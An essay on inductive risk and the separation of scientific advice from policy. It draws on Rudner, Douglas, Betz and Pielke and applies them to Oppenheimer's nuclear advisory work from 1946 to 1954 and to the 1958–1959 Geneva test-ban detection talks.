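Inductive risk, a term Carl Hempel introduced in 1965, is the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence. In Rudner's simplest example, we would want much more confidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. The statistics are the same in both cases. A researcher who tests at the 5 per cent level has accepted a certain risk of a false positive, and no theorem determines that figure.

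Rudner also gave a nuclear example. Before the first bomb test, and before the Chicago reactor first went above its critical level, the Manhattan Project scientists had to accept the hypothesis that no uncontrollable chain reaction would spread. He wanted to know what probability they had demanded, why they had not demanded a higher one, and whether they had ever consciously framed the problem that way.

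Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them. A seismologist can say that a tremor has a 30 per cent chance of being a nuclear test, and the president can decide whether that is enough to act on. Jeffrey also noted that errors are hard to weigh when a hypothesis does not lead to one particular action. A government might use the seismologist's finding to request an inspection, denounce a treaty or resume its own tests. A mistake would do very different harm in each case, so the seismologist could not set one standard of proof to suit them all.

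Rudner anticipated the reply that scientists can avoid value judgements by reporting only probabilities. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 30 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 30 per cent, and that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement. This seems a little too quick, because a person can be 30 per cent confident of something without first accepting a claim about that confidence. But the argument does apply to an adviser, who has to write down a number and send it to someone.

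Henschen, in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, thinks that Rudner's successors have never refuted Jeffrey or Isaac Levi. Levi distinguished deciding what to believe from deciding how to act, and held that only decisions about action presuppose value judgements. Levi's distinction may keep value judgements out of a scientist's private conclusions, but deciding what to tell a president is a decision about action.

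*The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2022) grants that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument, but defends his conclusion for science advisers in particular, partly by reconsidering the form in which they must communicate their results. For instance, an agency might want every finding graded as low, medium or high confidence. A scientist whose estimate falls between two grades would have to round it, and rounding up risks a different mistake from rounding down.

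### Douglas and Betz

The philosopher Heather Douglas gave Jeffrey's opponents a better argument by examining the choices scientists make before anyone calculates a probability. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), she argued that scientists run inductive risks when they choose a method, classify their data and interpret the results. Officials never see most of these choices, so they cannot weigh the consequences themselves.

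Her main case is research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, cause cancer. In a study that became central to American regulation, toxicologists at Dow Chemical dosed rats for two years and examined slides of their livers. In 1978 they reported tumours in 20 of the 50 female rats given the middle dose. A pathologist working for the Environmental Protection Agency looked at the same slides in 1980 and counted 27. In 1990 seven pathologists, whom a contractor had assembled at the paper industry's request, counted 9, settling their disagreements over slides by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation after the last count.

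A pathologist who calls every borderline slide harmless will miss some cancers, which may harm the public, while one who calls them all malignant will impose needless costs on industry. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would normally help, but in this study the livers from the higher doses showed visible signs of poisoning, which could reveal the dose. The three counts show how much room pathologists had for judgement in reading the slides. They do not prove that anyone's values affected the results, because pathologists had adopted a new classification system in the 1980s, which could also have changed the counts.

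Douglas held that a value can never count as evidence that a claim is true, so scientists may not accept a claim because they hope it is true. Values may only help them decide how much evidence is enough, given the consequences of a mistake. She also thought that scientists who ignored the foreseeable results of their errors would be claiming an exemption from ordinary moral responsibility.

Betz defends the value-free ideal against Rudner and Douglas. He accepts that their argument would be very strong if advisers had to give plain answers, such as that dioxins do or do not cause cancer, but he argues that advisers can give hedged answers. They can report a range, run several models instead of one, vary the threshold for statistical significance, or state their assumptions in the form "if we accept these error rates, we find this". Unlike Jeffrey, Betz does not require a probability. When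 nobody can estimate one, the adviser can still say which outcomes are possible and which the evidence rules out. Betz imagines a "frank scientist" who tells policymakers this and leaves them to decide how much risk to take.

His working model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. Its guidance to authors distinguishes six states of knowledge, from a variable that scientists barely understand to one for which they can give a full probability distribution, and recommends a kind of statement for each.

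Douglas had already answered this in a 2009 book that Betz quotes, arguing that an estimate of uncertainty can itself be wrong, so the scientist still has to judge whether it is accurate enough. Betz responds that scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is as secure as the statement that plutonium is toxic, which everybody takes for granted.

Scientists can hedge their claims, but the result may be useless. "This tremor might have been a nuclear test" is very unlikely to be wrong, but it gives a president almost no help in deciding whether to accuse another country. Elliott makes this objection in *Arguments against the Value-Free Ideal* and adds that deciding how much to hedge is itself a value judgement. He also doubts that scientists could refer all their smaller choices about data and methods to officials. According to Elliott, most scholars who work on the subject no longer think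 the value-free ideal is tenable. Betz himself treats the ideal as a goal to approach, and admits that scientists may lack the time or money to find and state every uncertainty.

Advice can stay separate from decisions without the value-free ideal. Officials can keep control of a policy even if the analysis contains value judgements, so long as the adviser identifies the ones that could change the answer. Rudner similarly thought that objectivity required scientists to be precise about which value judgements they were making, and that those who made them unconsciously left part of their method out of control. Douglas's argument remains a problem for the rule when the judgements are too many, or too deep in the data, for the adviser to list.

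### An invented example: how many false alarms?

Suppose a network monitors a test ban. Each year it records 100 doubtful tremors that are small earthquakes or mine blasts, and one that is a secret nuclear test. The operators can choose between two settings. Setting A, the more sensitive one, gives 10 false alarms a year and misses 10 per cent of tests. Setting B gives 1 false alarm a year but misses 40 per cent of tests.

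| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms in ten years | 100 | 10 |
| Tests missed in ten years | 1 | 4 |
| Chance that a given alarm is a real test | about 8% | about 38% |

Over ten years, setting A catches three more tests than setting B but raises 90 more false alarms, or 30 for each extra test caught. Setting A is therefore the right choice only for someone who thinks that a missed test is worse than 30 false alarms.

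A seismologist can supply the table and the figure of 30, but seismology cannot establish whether a missed test is really 30 times as bad as a false alarm. A false alarm might mean a wasted inspection or a public accusation against an innocent country. A missed test might give the cheating state a new warhead or almost nothing. Two officials who agreed on all the seismic data could still reasonably make different choices, one putting the ratio at 20 and choosing B, the other putting it at 50 and choosing A.

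If the seismologist picks a setting and reports only "alarm" or "no alarm", Rudner's objection applies in full, because picking the setting already settles the policy question. Reporting probabilities, as Jeffrey recommended, is much better. An official who knows that an alarm under setting A has about an 8 per cent chance of being a test will treat it differently from an alarm under setting B.

Douglas's argument applies to the inputs, because the error rates must come from past records and someone had to decide which old tremors were explosions. If a stricter classification raised the share of tests missed under A from 10 to 20 per cent, the break-even figure would rise from 30 to 45. Betz's frank scientist would then report a range of 30 to 45 and explain where it came from. The official who put the ratio at 20 would still choose B, and the one who put it at 50 would still choose A. Only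 an official whose ratio fell between 30 and 45 would need to know more about how the old tremors were classified.

The assumption of one secret test a year matters even more. If the other country cheats only once in ten years, the break-even figure rises from 30 to 300. The estimate of how often it cheats has to come from intelligence or a judgement about its leaders, not from seismology. Those leaders may also cheat more often if they learn that the network is on setting B. A careful adviser would say that the figure is 30 if there is one secret test a year, and say who supplied that assumption.

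### Pielke's four roles

The political scientist Roger Pielke offers a vocabulary for how far an adviser may go. Pielke (2012), in *Four idealized roles of science in policy and politics*, introduces it with a visitor who asks a local where to have dinner, and who could get four different kinds of help. The monitoring example can stand in for the restaurant:

- **The pure scientist** publishes research on how seismic waves travel and takes no part in the choice of setting.
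- **The science arbiter** answers factual questions that the official asks, such as how many false alarms setting A would give. As the Swiss science website naturalsciences.ch explains the role, the arbiter does not tell the decision-maker what to prefer.
- **The issue advocate** tries to narrow the choice, often to one option, and might urge the official to adopt setting A.
- **The honest broker of policy alternatives** sets out the range of options and what each involves. These might include A, B, more stations or a right to inspect the sites of doubtful tremors.

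The separation rule clearly permits the arbiter and the broker. It allows the advocate to speak as a citizen but not to pass off a preference as a technical result. Pielke is most scornful of advocates who do that. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, he calls them stealth issue advocates, people who hide their advocacy behind a façade of science. The seismologist in the example who announced that the science required setting A would be one. Wohlstetter had made the same complaint more than forty years before Pielke's scheme appeared.

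The role a scientist prefers depends partly on their view of democracy. According to a review in American Scientist, Pielke contrasts two such views. In the one he names after James Madison, politics is a contest between interest groups, and scientists use their knowledge to support one side, like any other advocates. In the one he takes from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, experts should clarify the options so that others can choose between them.

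The roles are harder to tell apart in practice. Betz holds up the IPCC as a model of value-free advice, but according to *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?* in Issues in Science and Technology, Pielke accused it of stealth advocacy because of assumptions built into its analysis. Both could be right, since a report can hedge every forecast carefully and still rest on an assumption that its readers would dispute.

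### What the rule cannot settle

The rule covers what an adviser should put in a report. It gives little guidance on what to do if an official then misquotes the report in public or keeps it secret because it is inconvenient. It also can't stop officials from choosing an adviser like Teller over one like Bethe.

Above all, this argument leaves open who chooses the question. Hoyningen-Huene (2023), in *Objectivity, value-free science, and inductive risk*, describes the value-free ideal as barring outside values from the assessment of evidence but allowing them to influence the choice of topic. Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, argues that values are essential for deciding which questions are significant, and that society should make those choices. He would have advisers state the values as separate premises, without endorsing them, and draw up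 several policy packages to serve different social goals.

This is sensible advice, but someone still has to decide how many packages to prepare and for which goals. The network's operators had two settings because somebody had framed the problem that way. More stations might reduce both false alarms and missed tests, but a science arbiter asked only to compare A with B would answer that question and not mention them. An honest broker would add the stations, and perhaps inspections, but would still have to decide where to end the list.

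The way an official frames a question affects the advice scientists give, and so can affect the decision. Stimson would have had a less useful answer from the Scientific Panel in 1945 if he had asked only what a demonstration could show and to whom. An official who opposes a test ban can ask whether monitors would catch every violation, and an honest seismologist has to say no. On the same evidence, the answer may be yes if an official who favours the ban asks whether monitors would catch any test large enough to matter, but somebody must first decide how large that is.

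## Oppenheimer as government adviser, 1946–1954

Von Hippel describes Oppenheimer as the American government's leading technical adviser on nuclear weapons for about five years after the war. Officials asked him in 1946 how the world might stop countries from building atomic bombs, and in 1949 whether the United States should build a hydrogen bomb. Both questions required more than technical judgment. In 1954 the government used his answer about the hydrogen bomb against him.

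### The 1946 plan for international ownership

In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada declared that they wanted international control of atomic energy. In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, to study possible controls. The committee appointed five consultants. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency, chaired the group. Three others were executives of telephone, chemical and electrical companies, and Oppenheimer was the only physicist.

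Barnard, Oppenheimer and their colleagues at first expected to describe several schemes, with the strengths and limits of each, and to recommend none. In Pielke's terms, they set out to be honest brokers. After seven weeks of nearly full-time work, they agreed on one plan, which *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) recommended as a starting point for negotiation.

Like most people who had thought about the problem, the consultants at first wanted a ban on atomic weapons, enforced by inspectors, but they gave the idea up. A reactor that generates power can also make plutonium, so an inspector would have to work out what its owners meant to do with the plutonium. Watching a single uranium enrichment plant would take an estimated 300 inspectors. Inspectors who only policed other people's work would also fall behind the technology, and they could not look for a factory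 that worked on a principle they had never heard of. But the consultants said their main reasons were political and organisational. If rival nations ran these plants, each would suspect the others of cheating and so have a motive to cheat as well.

The consultants found a better approach in the physics. Uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, and thorium is useful only if uranium is also available. A bomb-builder therefore has to obtain uranium ore, produce enough plutonium or uranium-235 from it, and turn that material into a weapon. The consultants called an activity dangerous if it solved any one of these problems. Dangerous activities included uranium mining, enrichment, plutonium production and research on atomic explosives. They thought nations and private firms could safely use radioactive tracers and small research reactors.

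*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that an international authority own and run everything on the dangerous list, which would make cheating much easier to recognise. When nations may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors have to find out where the ore goes. If only the authority may mine it, any other mine is a violation, whatever its stated purpose, and other governments can act long before anyone has a bomb. The authority's engineers would also be more likely to notice new methods because they would be doing the work themselves. Once the plan was in full operation, no nation would legally own atomic weapons, stockpiles of fissile material or production plants.

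The consultants used technical analysis to identify where a violation would first become visible, but they could not determine this way whether governments would give up their mines and plants, and they left that to the negotiators. Acheson's committee also left open when the United States would stop making bombs, because it considered this a decision of the highest policy. The American government took a revised version of the proposal, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations, where the Soviet Union blocked it.

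### Denatured fuel

The consultants also relied on a technical claim that was too strong. They wrote that uranium-235 and plutonium could be "denatured" by mixing in another isotope of the same element. Isotopes of an element behave alike chemically, so a country would need a separation plant like the huge wartime works at Oak Ridge, though smaller, to recover the pure material. Denatured material would still run a reactor, but the consultants thought that nobody could make an effective bomb from it by any known method. They therefore classed large power reactors as safe if they burned denatured fuel, and estimated that nations and private firms might run about half of all atomic power this way. They warned that later discoveries could change this assessment.

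The State Department published the plan on 28 March, and people soon asked how safe denatured material was. Groves called together twelve scientists from the bomb project, including Oppenheimer, Bethe and Seaborg. Their statement, which the Department of State (1946) released on 9 April, made a weaker claim than the plan had. The scientists wrote that in some cases denaturing would not prevent a weapon but would make it much less effective. They thought that building a separation plant and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years. But other countries would be unwise to count on even a year's warning unless they could be reasonably sure that no such plant already existed. The scientists blamed some of the public misunderstanding on secrecy, which kept the government from publishing the technical facts.

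A later American test cast more doubt on denatured plutonium. According to the Department of Energy's *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium*, American scientists exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium in 1962, with a yield below 20 kilotons. The government kept this secret until 1977. Jones (2013) points out that the government has never revealed how much plutonium-240, the isotope that spoils plutonium for weapons, the device contained. In 1962 officials called any plutonium with more than 7 per cent plutonium-240 reactor-grade, but they now call plutonium with 7 to 19 per cent fuel-grade. The test shows that somewhat impure plutonium can explode, but not how impure it can be and still explode.

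If denatured plutonium can make a usable bomb, power reactors that burn it count as dangerous, and the authority would have had to run them too. The rest of the plan does not depend on denaturing. The consultants had written that someone would have to keep re-examining the line between safe and dangerous activities. But in 1946 only people with access to secret data could do that, so the public had to wait for the same scientists to correct themselves.

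### The hydrogen bomb question

Oppenheimer chaired the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) shows how his position on the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super, changed. In 1944 he recommended that the government pursue it after the war, but he turned against it on moral grounds in late 1945, and from 1947 he supported a slow research effort. Very little work followed, and Teller later counted only three senior physicists who had worked on it between 1947 and 1949, for a total of eleven months.

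The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 made the matter urgent. Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, called for a "quantum jump," an intensive effort on the Super. Lawrence and the physicist Luis Alvarez told members of Congress and the Commission that the Soviet Union might already be ahead.

The Commission asked its advisers whether the Super should take priority over better fission bombs, which would compete with it for neutrons, and how much money and scientific talent it would require. It also asked whether one Super would be worth two, five or fifty existing bombs, and whether the United States would clearly use such a weapon if it had one, though physicists had no special knowledge of whether a president would do so.

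Eight of the nine members met in Washington at the end of October. Seaborg was in Europe, and had written to Oppenheimer that he deplored the prospect of a huge effort but could not conclude that the country should refuse to make it. Oppenheimer had written on 21 October that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon". James Conant, a chemist and the president of Harvard, was firmly against it on moral grounds, and Oppenheimer later attributed his change of mind to Conant's influence. Fermi also began the weekend thinking the country had to explore the weapon, but by the end he was calling it evil.

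The General Advisory Committee (1949) put its members' recommendations on the Super in two annexes, which it described as attached to the report but not part of it. In the report itself, the committee favoured producing more fissile material, developing atomic weapons for the battlefield, and testing the "booster", a fission bomb made more efficient by a little fusion fuel. The members did not oppose nuclear weapons in general, or even research on fusion.

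They then described the Super, in which a fission bomb would ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, probably with the help of tritium, which is heavier still and much scarcer. Nobody could be confident that a design would work until it had been built and exploded, but the advisers gave "an imaginative and concerted attack on the problem" a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Deuterium was cheap, and once designers had solved the problem of igniting it, they could use as much as an aircraft or ship could carry. The advisers expected a bomb some hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones, able to devastate hundreds of square miles. They could not tell whether it would be cheaper than fission bombs for the same area of damage.

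Conant, Oppenheimer and four others signed the majority annex, which opposed the Super without conditions. They argued that using it would mean deciding to slaughter a vast number of civilians, and that it might become "a weapon of genocide". Owning it, they argued, would turn world opinion against the United States. They also argued that building it would not deter the Soviet Union from doing the same, and that the existing stockpile of atomic bombs could answer a Soviet attack about as effectively. They hoped the United States could set an example of limits on war by choosing not to develop it.

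Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi used stronger moral language but left more room for a change of policy. They called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", and wanted the president to invite other nations to pledge not to build it. They thought the United States could probably detect a test that broke the pledge, even without inspectors. Galison and Bernstein see a gap in this argument. Fermi and Rabi also believed that atomic bombs were enough for retaliation, so they needed to explain why a Soviet refusal should affect the American decision.

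Because of the annexes, an official could accept the technical account and reject the recommendations. But the separation was incomplete, since the committee also wrote in the technical part that the Super would carry the policy of "exterminating civilian populations" much further than the atomic bomb had.

### Truman's decision

On 9 November the commissioners split three to two against the Super. They usually decided on new weapons themselves after consulting the Defense Department, but this time they told the president in a report that the Commission could not make the final decision itself (the report is included in the Department of State's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*).

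Strauss and Henry Smyth, the only physicist among the commissioners, debated the hydrogen bomb in writing on a sheet of paper. Smyth agreed that the Soviet Union could probably build the weapon and might well try. Strauss then asked whether the United States could risk not having it. "I don't know," Smyth wrote, and asked whether the country could risk the international situation it was helping to create.

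The Joint Chiefs of Staff told the Secretary of Defense on 23 November that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the Super and the United States not to. They disagreed with the advisers on cost and thought military considerations decisively outweighed the moral objections. Yet the military had not thought very hard about using the weapon, and the chairman of the Pentagon committee that dealt with the Commission admitted that analysts had still not worked out what it would add to existing bombs.

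Rabi later complained that the scientists who wanted the Super had defied the rules by lobbying for it. Galison and Bernstein defend them, arguing that Oppenheimer was lobbying too and that his opponents had no official committee to lobby through.

Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that the United States would try to build the hydrogen bomb. The separation of advice from decision had worked in the sense that an elected official heard conflicting advice and chose. But the General Advisory Committee had also asked the government to declassify enough information for a public statement about the weapon and its effects. Much as in 1945, the public learned of the decision only after a largely secret debate.

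### The advice and later events

Some of the committee's claims can now be compared with the record of nuclear tests. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (York, 1975) sets out most of that record.

| Claim in October 1949 | Later events |
|---|---|
| Technical: better than even chance of a weapon within five years | The United States exploded its first large thermonuclear device, Mike, in November 1952, with a yield of 10 megatons |
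| Technical: no experiment short of an actual test would add much confidence | A limited fusion test in 1951, called George, gave Teller the confidence to proceed |
| Strategic: "by no means certain" that the Soviet Union would succeed within a decade | The Soviet Union tested a true superbomb in November 1955 |
| Strategic: American restraint might set an example | Nobody tried it, and the Soviet Union began a high-priority programme at about the time of Truman's decision |
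| Strategic (Fermi and Rabi): the United States could probably detect a test | The United States detected the first Soviet test involving fusion, in August 1953 |

The five-year forecast was right, but partly by luck. When scientists wrote Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* in August 1950, they still could not say whether any thermonuclear weapon was feasible. In 1951, Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam came up with the design that worked, which the committee could not have known about when it made its forecast. Oppenheimer then dropped his opposition. Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* attributes the change largely to his belief that the Soviet Union would inevitably build a hydrogen bomb.

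Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, attacked the moral argument against the Super, which no test could prove right or wrong. He asked Truman how one Super that scorched 1,000 square miles differed morally from 143 fission bombs that destroyed the same area. Oliver Buckley, the director of Bell Laboratories, had raised much the same point inside the General Advisory Committee, and Conant had answered only that there were grades of morality. A better answer, which the advisers did not give, would be that a country finds it easier to decide on one bomb than on 143.

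The advisers' moral case against the Super relied on its size. Fermi and Rabi wrote that the Super was an advantage only at 100 to 1,000 times the power of ordinary atomic bombs, and so could not be confined to a military target. The full committee saw no chance that smaller versions would be an economical alternative to fission bombs. This was a technical error. In *Ask a Scientist* (Negin, 2023), the physicist Dylan Spaulding says that most of the present American arsenal consists of thermonuclear weapons with yields 10 to 80 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Such a weapon could still destroy a city, but an argument against bombs of unlimited size would need further support to apply to it.

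### York's alternative histories

Supporters of the Super believed the committee's advice would have left the United States behind. Teller wrote in October 1949 that if the Soviet Union demonstrated a Super first, the American situation would be "hopeless". Others said that renouncing the weapon meant choosing to become a second-class power, or even amounted to surrender. Many also thought restraint could achieve nothing. Bridger quotes Wigner's later opinion that someone would have invented the hydrogen bomb by 1960 even if Teller had never been born.

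Herbert York was well qualified to judge this. He was the first director of the Livermore laboratory, which the government opened in 1952 after Teller campaigned for a second weapons laboratory. In 1958 he objected that a test ban was beyond the competence of the president's scientists, but about twenty years later he led the American side in negotiations for one.

York imagined two histories in which the United States gave up the Super in 1950 but kept improving its fission bombs, while the Soviet Union did not follow its example. In both, the Soviet test of August 1953 takes place as it did in reality. That device used some fusion fuel but yielded only a few hundred kilotons. The United States would not have been behind, because it had already tested a 500-kiloton pure fission bomb in November 1952. York thought the Soviet test would then have prompted a large American programme, with data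 from the booster tests and better computers than the real programme had in 1950.

In what York called the "worst plausible" history, the Soviet Union still tests its superbomb in November 1955, and the United States tests one between September 1955 and April 1956, at most about five months after the Soviet test. York considered such a delay unimportant because a country usually needs several years to turn a first test into a significant number of weapons, and the United States had the greater capacity to produce them.

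York thought that if the United States had delayed, the Soviet test would most probably have come only in 1957 or 1958, after the American one. Without the Mike test, Soviet scientists would not have known that a much better design existed, and would have had no fallout to analyse. York also saw a chance, much less than even, that a delay would have allowed Eisenhower and Khrushchev to agree on limits before either side had the weapon. He thought the benefit would have been great enough to justify some risk.

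York makes a strong case against the prediction of military disaster. His argument is probably weakest on the Soviet delay, which depends on how much Soviet scientists learned from Mike, although his worst case does not assume a delay. He says less about the fear that a Soviet lead of even a few months would frighten allies or embolden Soviet leaders. General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had told the advisers in 1949 that the weapon's chief value was "psychological", and comparing test dates and stockpiles cannot really address that concern. When he wrote, York also knew things about the Soviet programme that nobody in Washington knew in January 1950.

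### The security hearing

In December 1953 the Commission, which Strauss now chaired, suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. Kenneth Nichols, the officer who had handled Szilard's petition in 1945, sent the letter of charges. Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's past associations with Communists, but Nichols also accused him of opposing the hydrogen bomb, even after Truman's decision, and of discouraging others from working on it. A three-member board heard the case in April and May 1954.

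Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* printed part of the cross-examination. Oppenheimer testified that the committee had told the Commission its opposition to the super bomb could not be unqualified and permanent. Roger Robb, the Commission's lawyer, then read him the majority annex's statement that a super bomb "should never be produced", and asked whether it meant opposing only a crash programme. Oppenheimer conceded that it meant opposing the programme altogether. Robb also questioned his statement that the committee had been surprisingly unanimous.

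Oppenheimer's confidential advice had become evidence about his honesty and reliability. Some supporters of the Super went further and suggested that the committee had made the technical prospects look worse than they were to support its moral objections. York rejects this, and the accusation is hard to reconcile with the committee's estimate of a better than even chance of success.

Teller testified against Oppenheimer. He said he did not consider Oppenheimer disloyal, but had often found his actions confused and complicated, and would feel safer with public matters in other hands. Teller was judging Oppenheimer's advice more than his discretion with secrets.

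The board voted two to one against restoring the clearance. The majority found Oppenheimer loyal and discreet but called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing, partly because he had shown too little enthusiasm for the programme. On 29 June the Commission upheld the result by four votes to one. Its majority said it based the decision on defects of character and on his associations, not on his opinions about the bomb. Strauss, who voted against him, and Smyth, who cast the only vote in his favour, had also disagreed over the bomb as commissioners in 1949.

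A stricter separation of advice from decision might have helped Oppenheimer a little. Without the annex, Robb would have had no such sentence to read out. But the Commission had asked for the committee's views on whether the country would use the weapon. Officials can also accuse an adviser of lacking enthusiasm even if the adviser gives only technical answers.

The hearing ended Oppenheimer's career as a government adviser. He died in 1967. In December 2022, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm, whose department had inherited the Commission's weapons work, vacated the 1954 decision, saying that the Commission had followed a flawed process and broken its own rules.

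## The Geneva experts and the partial test ban, 1958–1963

In 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific contaminated a Japanese fishing boat. One crew member died and several others became seriously ill. Protests against testing spread, and by 1957 American and Soviet diplomats were discussing a test ban as a manageable first step toward arms control. The Soviet Union wanted to stop testing first and arrange monitoring later, but the United States would not sign anything until it knew how to detect violations.

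Eisenhower proposed that scientists from both sides work out how to detect tests before the diplomats negotiated. Khrushchev at first refused, saying a ban was a political matter. Eisenhower wrote back in April 1958 that such studies were "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) reports that the two governments understood this sentence differently. Soviet officials thought it meant that a treaty would follow and the technical talks were a formality. American officials wanted the talks to show whether a treaty was feasible. Khrushchev agreed to the talks in May.

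Eisenhower's own advisers had already mixed the technical and political questions. That spring a committee under Bethe reported that 24 stations in the Soviet Union and mobile inspection teams could detect underground explosions down to 1 or 2 kilotons. It also judged that a ban would bring the United States large political advantages at little risk, although no diplomat or political scientist sat on the committee. Teller made the fair technical objection that the committee had ignored deliberate evasion.

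### The Conference of Experts

The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. James Fisk led the American delegation, which included Robert Bacher and Ernest Lawrence. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* describes Fisk as neutral on a test ban, Bacher as a moderate supporter and Lawrence as an opponent. Lawrence fell ill, went home and died soon afterwards. British, French and Canadian scientists joined the Western side. The geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov led the Soviet delegation, and Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania also sent delegations.

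The experts had to work out how to detect violations of a ban, but had no mandate to discuss whether testing should stop. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told reporters that he did not expect the American scientists to need political guidance, and the State Department sent only three fairly junior observers. The Soviet delegation included a high-ranking diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account the CIA later declassified, Scoville says the Soviets spent the first two days trying to get a promise that testing would end if the conference succeeded.

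The experts found explosions in the air and the oceans fairly easy to detect, because these produce sound waves, radio signals or radioactive debris. If a tester buried a bomb deeply enough to trap the debris, only seismic waves would reveal the explosion. The experts had data from just one such explosion, Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton test that the United States had carried out in Nevada in September 1957.

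The experts also had to tell explosions from earthquakes, since about ten earthquakes a day produce waves as strong as Rainier's. The only accepted method was to look at the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the first wave should lift the ground at all distant stations, while an earthquake should lift it at some and lower it at others. The experts decided that at least five stations had to record a clear first movement.

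Two young American physicists calculated that a worldwide network would need about 650 stations to identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to 1 kiloton or more. Fedorov proposed 100 to 110 posts, supplemented by existing earthquake observatories. The Western experts replied that a government could make an explosion look like an earthquake by switching a few wires in its own observatories.

William Penney, the head of the British delegation, then suggested 160 to 170 land posts, each with about ten seismometers, and ten ships. This network would identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to 5 kilotons or more. Between 20 and 100 such events a year would remain unexplained, and inspectors would have to visit the sites. Both sides accepted the plan. They reached agreement largely by lowering the standard from 1 kiloton to 5.

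The Soviet experts made concessions, accepting the principle of inspection, foreign observers on flights to collect debris, and 15 to 20 control posts on Soviet territory with at least 30 people in each. Scoville reports that Western delegates who had suspected the Soviet Union of planning secret tests changed their minds, partly because it had pressed for a network sensitive enough to detect 1-kiloton explosions. Their inference was reasonable, but they had no special competence to judge Soviet intentions. The conference left open who could order an inspection. The West wanted every suspicious event to lead to one, while the Soviet Union wanted a veto.

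### New data and the big hole

Negotiations for a treaty opened in Geneva on 31 October 1958. That month the United States had finished Hardtack II, a test series that included several underground explosions. On 5 January 1959 the chief American negotiator told Tsarapkin that the new data made detection look harder than the experts had believed. The first movement of the ground was difficult to read against background noise. American seismologists also thought they had overestimated the size of Rainier's signal, because the seven best stations had given unusually strong readings.

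With a weaker signal, each explosion resembled a smaller earthquake, and small earthquakes are much more common than large ones. The Americans now thought the Geneva network would identify 90 per cent of events only above about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that between 700 and 3,000 earthquakes a year could not be distinguished from 5-kiloton explosions.

Decoupling, or exploding a bomb in a large cavity to muffle it, made the prospects look even worse. Physicists at RAND had worked out the theory at Teller's suggestion. A bomb packed tightly into rock permanently deforms the rock around it and sends out strong waves. In a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls stays low enough for the rock to spring back, and the waves are much weaker. Albert Latter of RAND calculated that this could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300.

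Seismologists measure the strength of a signal by its magnitude, on a scale where one whole unit stands for a tenfold change in the size of the waves. For a well-coupled explosion in the hard rock of the main Soviet test site, they eventually found this relation:

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

They published it only in 1992, so nobody in Geneva could have used it, but it shows what was at stake. The logarithm of 5 is about 0.70, so an undisguised 5-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of about 5.0. Decoupling by a factor of 70, the figure common in later debates, makes the waves 70 times smaller. The logarithm of 70 is 1.85, so the magnitude falls to about 3.1. Latter's factor of 300 would bring it down to 2.5. (Dividing the yield by 70 or 300, instead of the signal, gives 3.6 and 3.1 and makes decoupling look less effective than the theory claimed.)

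In 1959 Romney thought the Geneva network could reliably detect events only down to magnitude 4 to 4.5, so it would have missed the 5-kiloton test in either cavity. Richards and Zavales now put the limit at 3 to 3.5. On that estimate, the network might have detected the test if the cavity reduced the seismic signal by a factor of 70, but would have missed it if the factor was 300.

A government panel under Lloyd Berkner was less pessimistic. In March 1959 it concluded that exploding a bomb in a cavity would probably make it look about ten times smaller. The panel also thought engineers could improve the network. The U.S. State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement* proposes unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake regions, and about 100 seismometers at each control post instead of ten. The larger arrays would make signals 1.5 to 2.5 times stronger relative to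 the noise.

### Bethe presents the theory

Latter and Bethe explained decoupling to the Soviet experts in Geneva at the end of 1959. Latter, who had written a book with Teller, opposed a test ban. Bethe wanted one, even though the theory was the best argument yet that a country could cheat. Bethe later recalled that the Russians seemed stunned, because the idea implied that the Americans thought them capable of cheating on a massive scale. Soviet officials asked why a country serious about an agreement would spend money on ways to get around it.

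Bethe could hardly have helped the ban by keeping quiet. Teller had already criticised Bethe's 1958 panel for ignoring evasion, and Latter would still have presented the theory that a large cavity could muffle a nuclear test. Bethe's presence made the theory harder to dismiss as propaganda. He could accept it and still favour a ban, because it did not show that anyone could dig such an enormous cavity unnoticed.

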